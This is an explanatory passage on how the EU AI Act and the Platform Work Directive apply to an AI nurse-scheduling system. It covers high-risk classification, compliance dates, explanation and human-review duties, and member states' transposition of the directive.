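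A scheduler with neutral criteria can still be high-risk if it decides terms of work. According to the European Commission, these terms include working-time arrangements and rest periods, but only significant decisions count. A significant change to regular hours would count, but moving a lunch break within an assigned shift would not. A program that picks the next visit within a nurse's shift therefore seems less likely to be high-risk than one that draws up the monthly roster. A manager's approval does not take the system out of the high-risk category if the manager relies heavily on its output.

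The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a program that assigns shifts, rest periods and on-call time. It ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and how often they accept offers. Workers ranked lower may get fewer shifts and less pay. The Commission classifies the program as high-risk.

Even the check on worked hours could raise the question of whether the system monitors workers. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission does not treat a system as monitoring workers if the employer uses it only to meet external legal obligations. An agency that compares planned with worked hours only to enforce a legal limit would have a good case for this exception, but not if managers also used the data to rank nurses by speed.

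These interpretations could change. The European Commission notes in its companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *eu ai act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

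#### Dates

The high-risk duties for work allocation will not apply until December 2, 2027, the start date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A system already in use by then comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a policy for a new rule counts as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals' schedulers, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

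One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give developers a recognized way to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize work through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. It probably wouldn't cover a home-care agency that employs and schedules its own nurses in the usual way, but it might cover one that offers visits to nurses through an app. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that the practice has spread to health and care.

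The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the rules on automated management include rights to information, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. The table lists the main duties under the two laws.

| Duty | AI Act, for high-risk systems at work | Platform Work Directive |
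|---|---|---|
| Information | The employer tells workers and their representatives before using the system | The platform discloses which decisions it automates and the main factors in them |
| Explanation | Workers can ask for the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and the decision's main elements | Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that the system makes or supports |
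| Human control | Trained people must be able to override or stop the system | A person must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and workers can request a review, with a reply within two weeks |
| Consultation | No separate duty to consult | The platform consults representatives before introducing the system or changing it substantially |
| Records | The system logs events, and the employer keeps the logs for at least six months | The platform evaluates the effects of automated decisions at least every two years |

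A mask can provide part of an explanation. If B asks why V2 went to somebody else, the agency can use the log to show that B's trip exceeded 30 minutes. But if B asks why A got V1, the mask doesn't explain the choice, because it allowed both nurses. The network's scores determined the choice, and a list of logits would not help B understand it. The agency could compare B's score with the score B would have had after a shorter drive or with more hours left. It would then have to check that this explanation matches how the network behaves.

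Review and consultation also need people. A reviewer must have the power to change the assignment, and representatives may object to a rule that the mask applies perfectly, such as a travel limit that results in the same nurse repeatedly being sent to the most difficult patients. The AI Act's article on human oversight requires that reviewers can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which Goddard and colleagues measured.

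#### National laws

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and said about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists those three and Lithuania.

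Germany was among the countries that missed the date. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had urged the federal government to present a bill. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law. A platform that schedules workers in both Italy and Germany may therefore already owe these duties in Italy but not yet in Germany, even if it uses the same program and mask in both.
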